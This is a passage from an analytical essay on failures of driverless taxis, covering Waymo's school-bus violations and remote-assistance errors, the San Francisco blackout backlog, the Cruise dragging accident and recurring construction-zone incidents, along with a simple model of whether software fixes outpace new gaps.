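One of the Austin violations had a different cause. Waymo's cars can use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives a car information or advice but doesn't drive it. The car might send a question with its camera images and continue once it has an answer.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident on 12 January. At about 7:55 a.m. an empty Waymo car met a school bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its lights flashing and stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

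Here the software had the right rule, and it stopped and asked for help when it was uncertain, as most engineers would want. The human assistant then got it wrong, and the NTSB has not yet said why. In Zave and Jackson's terms, asking for help adds to K the assumption that whoever answers is right, and in this case that assumption was false.

Waymo's car was one of six vehicles that passed the bus. Three passed before the Waymo car sent its question, another passed before the assistant replied, and one followed the Waymo car through. The other five were ordinary passenger vehicles. Their drivers presumably knew what a stop arm meant, so having that tacit knowledge didn't ensure that they stopped.

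People pass stopped school buses in Austin about 7,000 times a year, according to School Transportation News. If half of those cases fall in the first half of the school year, Waymo's 24 were about one in 150 of them. Its cars did worse than average unless they made up at least one in 150 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. An assistant chief of the school district's police said that about 98% of the drivers ticketed in the first term had not received a second ticket (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, 2026). Comparing Waymo's repeated violations with that figure is harsh on the company, because a fleet meets far more buses than one person does.

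Koopman (2026), in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, calls Waymo's performance "shockingly bad compared to human drivers". A fair comparison would count violations per school bus encounter. Waymo's safety chief said in January that its cars handled thousands of these encounters a week nationwide, Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Waymo would still have to disclose how many were in Austin, and someone would have to count human drivers' encounters.

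Waymo could make remote assistance safer for questions like this one. A mistaken "Yes" delays an empty taxi by a minute or so, but a mistaken "No" may send it towards children. The company could require a second assistant to confirm a "No" before the car moves, or have the car wait until the bus leaves. Either would delay traffic slightly. It would be harder to ensure that an assistant is always available.

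### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025 a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described the effect on its cars in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer.

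For the first few hours this worked well enough. But at about 5 p.m. requests began arriving much faster than usual, the assistants fell behind, and some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m. its 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all at dark lights. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's staff or others had to move the rest, and emergency workers moved two of the cars.

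The cars had the rule and, by Waymo's account, could usually recognise a dark traffic light. The assistants' answers, as far as has been reported, were correct but too slow. Nobody had planned for hundreds of cars needing help at the same time. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the 829 cars normally sends a request every two hours and an answer takes 20 seconds. Three assistants can keep up. If a power failure makes each car send a request every ten minutes, the company needs 28 assistants. With only 20, the queue initially grows by about 23 cars a minute.

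Human drivers also hesitate at dark junctions, but they settle the matter on the spot by making eye contact, edging forward and waving one another through, without having to contact a central office. Waymo responded by supplying the missing context centrally. Its staff can now mark a district as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase.

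### The Cruise accident

On the night of 2 October 2023, also in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, but still hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

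Pulling over after a crash is usually good practice, because a car stopped in traffic may cause another crash. Cruise's software had a rule to keep the car where it was after certain kinds of collision, but it mistook this one for a side impact. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the woman's legs were visible to one of the cameras but that the software failed to recognise and track her.

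Better perception would have prevented the dragging, but a human driver might not have needed it. The driver would have known that someone had been in front of the car a second earlier and hadn't walked away, and would have got out to look. The car had no equivalent way to recognize that a pedestrian was unaccounted for.

Cruise's staff also mishandled the aftermath. Three weeks after the accident, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits, saying among other things that it had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had shown officials a video but had not pointed out the dragging. Learning from accidents depends on full reporting by companies, which have the most reason to withhold details when an accident is serious.

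Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A small fleet could drive for years without one, but a fleet covering four million miles a week would average one every two and a half to 25 weeks. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, so Cruise never drove far enough to show whether the change worked.

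### Roadworks, floods and police officers

In 2026 Waymo's cars had trouble with several other situations that most drivers understand without a rule.

| What the cars did | What a human driver would have known |
|---|---|
| Entered freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May, past closure signs or between cones | Cones close a lane even if it looks like the safer one. |
| Slowed down for flooded lanes on fast roads but did not always stop | The water may be too deep to cross. |
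| Tried to pass police cars that were weaving across a freeway to hold traffic back | The police want everyone to stay behind them. |
| Followed a police officer's directions until something hid the officer, and had a collision | The officer is still directing traffic. |

The flood case counts against the view that recognising a hazard is the hard part. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow without stopping after they had detected a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross. The hospital shuttle's engineers never thought of floods, but Waymo's software could respond badly even to a flood it had detected.

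Hogan describes the police manoeuvre, which Californians call a traffic break, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*. He had never heard of one when he moved to the state, and the first one he met confused him. He slowed down and stayed behind the police car anyway, because an officer swerving with the lights on probably wanted drivers to stay back. One journalist's recollection proves little, but it is a good example of someone handling an unfamiliar kind of situation.

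The construction zones are the clearest case of a gap that came back. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how Waymo restricted freeway driving after six incidents in Phoenix in April, then lifted the restrictions once it had changed its operations. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo found that the software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. By 29 June, the whole fleet had new software.

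In November three Waymo cars entered another closed construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. California barred the company from its freeways on 11 November, noting that the incidents had recurred despite the earlier corrections (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Waymo stopped using freeways in other states too. It filed a new recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, 2026).

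These cases also show how much a Good–Turing estimate depends on how the person sorting the log defines its categories. Broad categories can make a log look nearly complete even when almost every entry would look new under narrower ones. The seven cars in May could count as seven surprises or as one. "Passed a stopped school bus" could be one category or at least three, since one car couldn't detect the lights, others tried to get out of the way, and another got a wrong answer.

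### Whether the fixes are winning

Supporters of fixing gaps one at a time can point to the crash record. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites the newspaper's analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as it added cars. The rate was already far below that of human drivers.

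A car can avoid a crash without understanding the situation. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault behind its school bus recall or from the freeway closures in November. Its cars broke the rule about buses but were still checking for children. The general ability to avoid hitting things protects people from many mistakes that no engineer has listed, which may explain how injuries can become rarer while strange behaviour continues. This protection fails when the car can't perceive the person, as with Cruise. It is also weaker when other people rely on the rule, as road workers do when they turn their backs on a closed lane.

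The critics' best evidence is that a software update created one of the school bus faults. The rule about not impeding buses had been there before, but it caused this trouble only after the August release. A company may therefore be adding gaps as well as removing them. Suppose that each month it fixes a fraction f of the open gaps and its updates, together with changes on the roads, create c new ones. The number of open gaps settles where the two balance, at

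c / f

If the company fixes a tenth of the gaps each month and three new ones appear, the number of gaps settles at 30, whether it started at 300 or at 10. It can reach zero only if new gaps stop appearing. Waymo keeps adding cities and began offering freeway rides in 2025, so the number of new gaps each month is unlikely to be small.

How quickly the gaps run out depends largely on how general each fix is. The woman under the Cruise car and the police officer hidden from the Waymo car would probably be in different categories in any log, but both cases require knowing that people continue to exist when a camera loses sight of them. A system that learned this properly would close both gaps, and perhaps many that nobody has found, while a patch for hidden police officers would close only one. This is a reason to expect better models to bring faster progress than longer lists of rules, although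 the taxi record so far doesn't separate the effects of the two.

Even if the gaps do run out eventually, children in Austin shouldn't bear the risk while Waymo finds and fixes them. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the road when children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend operations when there is proof that its software is breaking a traffic law, and notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars.

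### Data that would show convergence

Falling crash rates show that a fleet is getting safer on the roads it already uses. To show that its gaps are running out, a company would need to publish more:

- the number of surprises per million miles, sorted into kinds by someone outside the company, with the share that appeared only once
- how often each kind recurred after its fix, per encounter with the situation and not just per mile
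- how many faults each software update introduced
- how often cars asked for remote assistance, how long they waited, and how many answers were wrong

Outsiders have little of this data. The number of school bus incidents is withheld in NHTSA's filing, and Waymo told the California regulator that it was voluntarily disclosing its stoppages during the power failure and still claimed the right to keep such figures confidential. News reports can't supply the missing data, because journalists are more likely to write about a surprise if it is new.

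Moving to a new city would be a good test. Suppose that before it starts there, the company publishes a Good–Turing estimate of 12% from its existing log. If about 12 of the first 100 surprises in the new city are of new kinds, the log was a fair guide to that city. If 40 are, the company had mostly been learning about the cities it already served.
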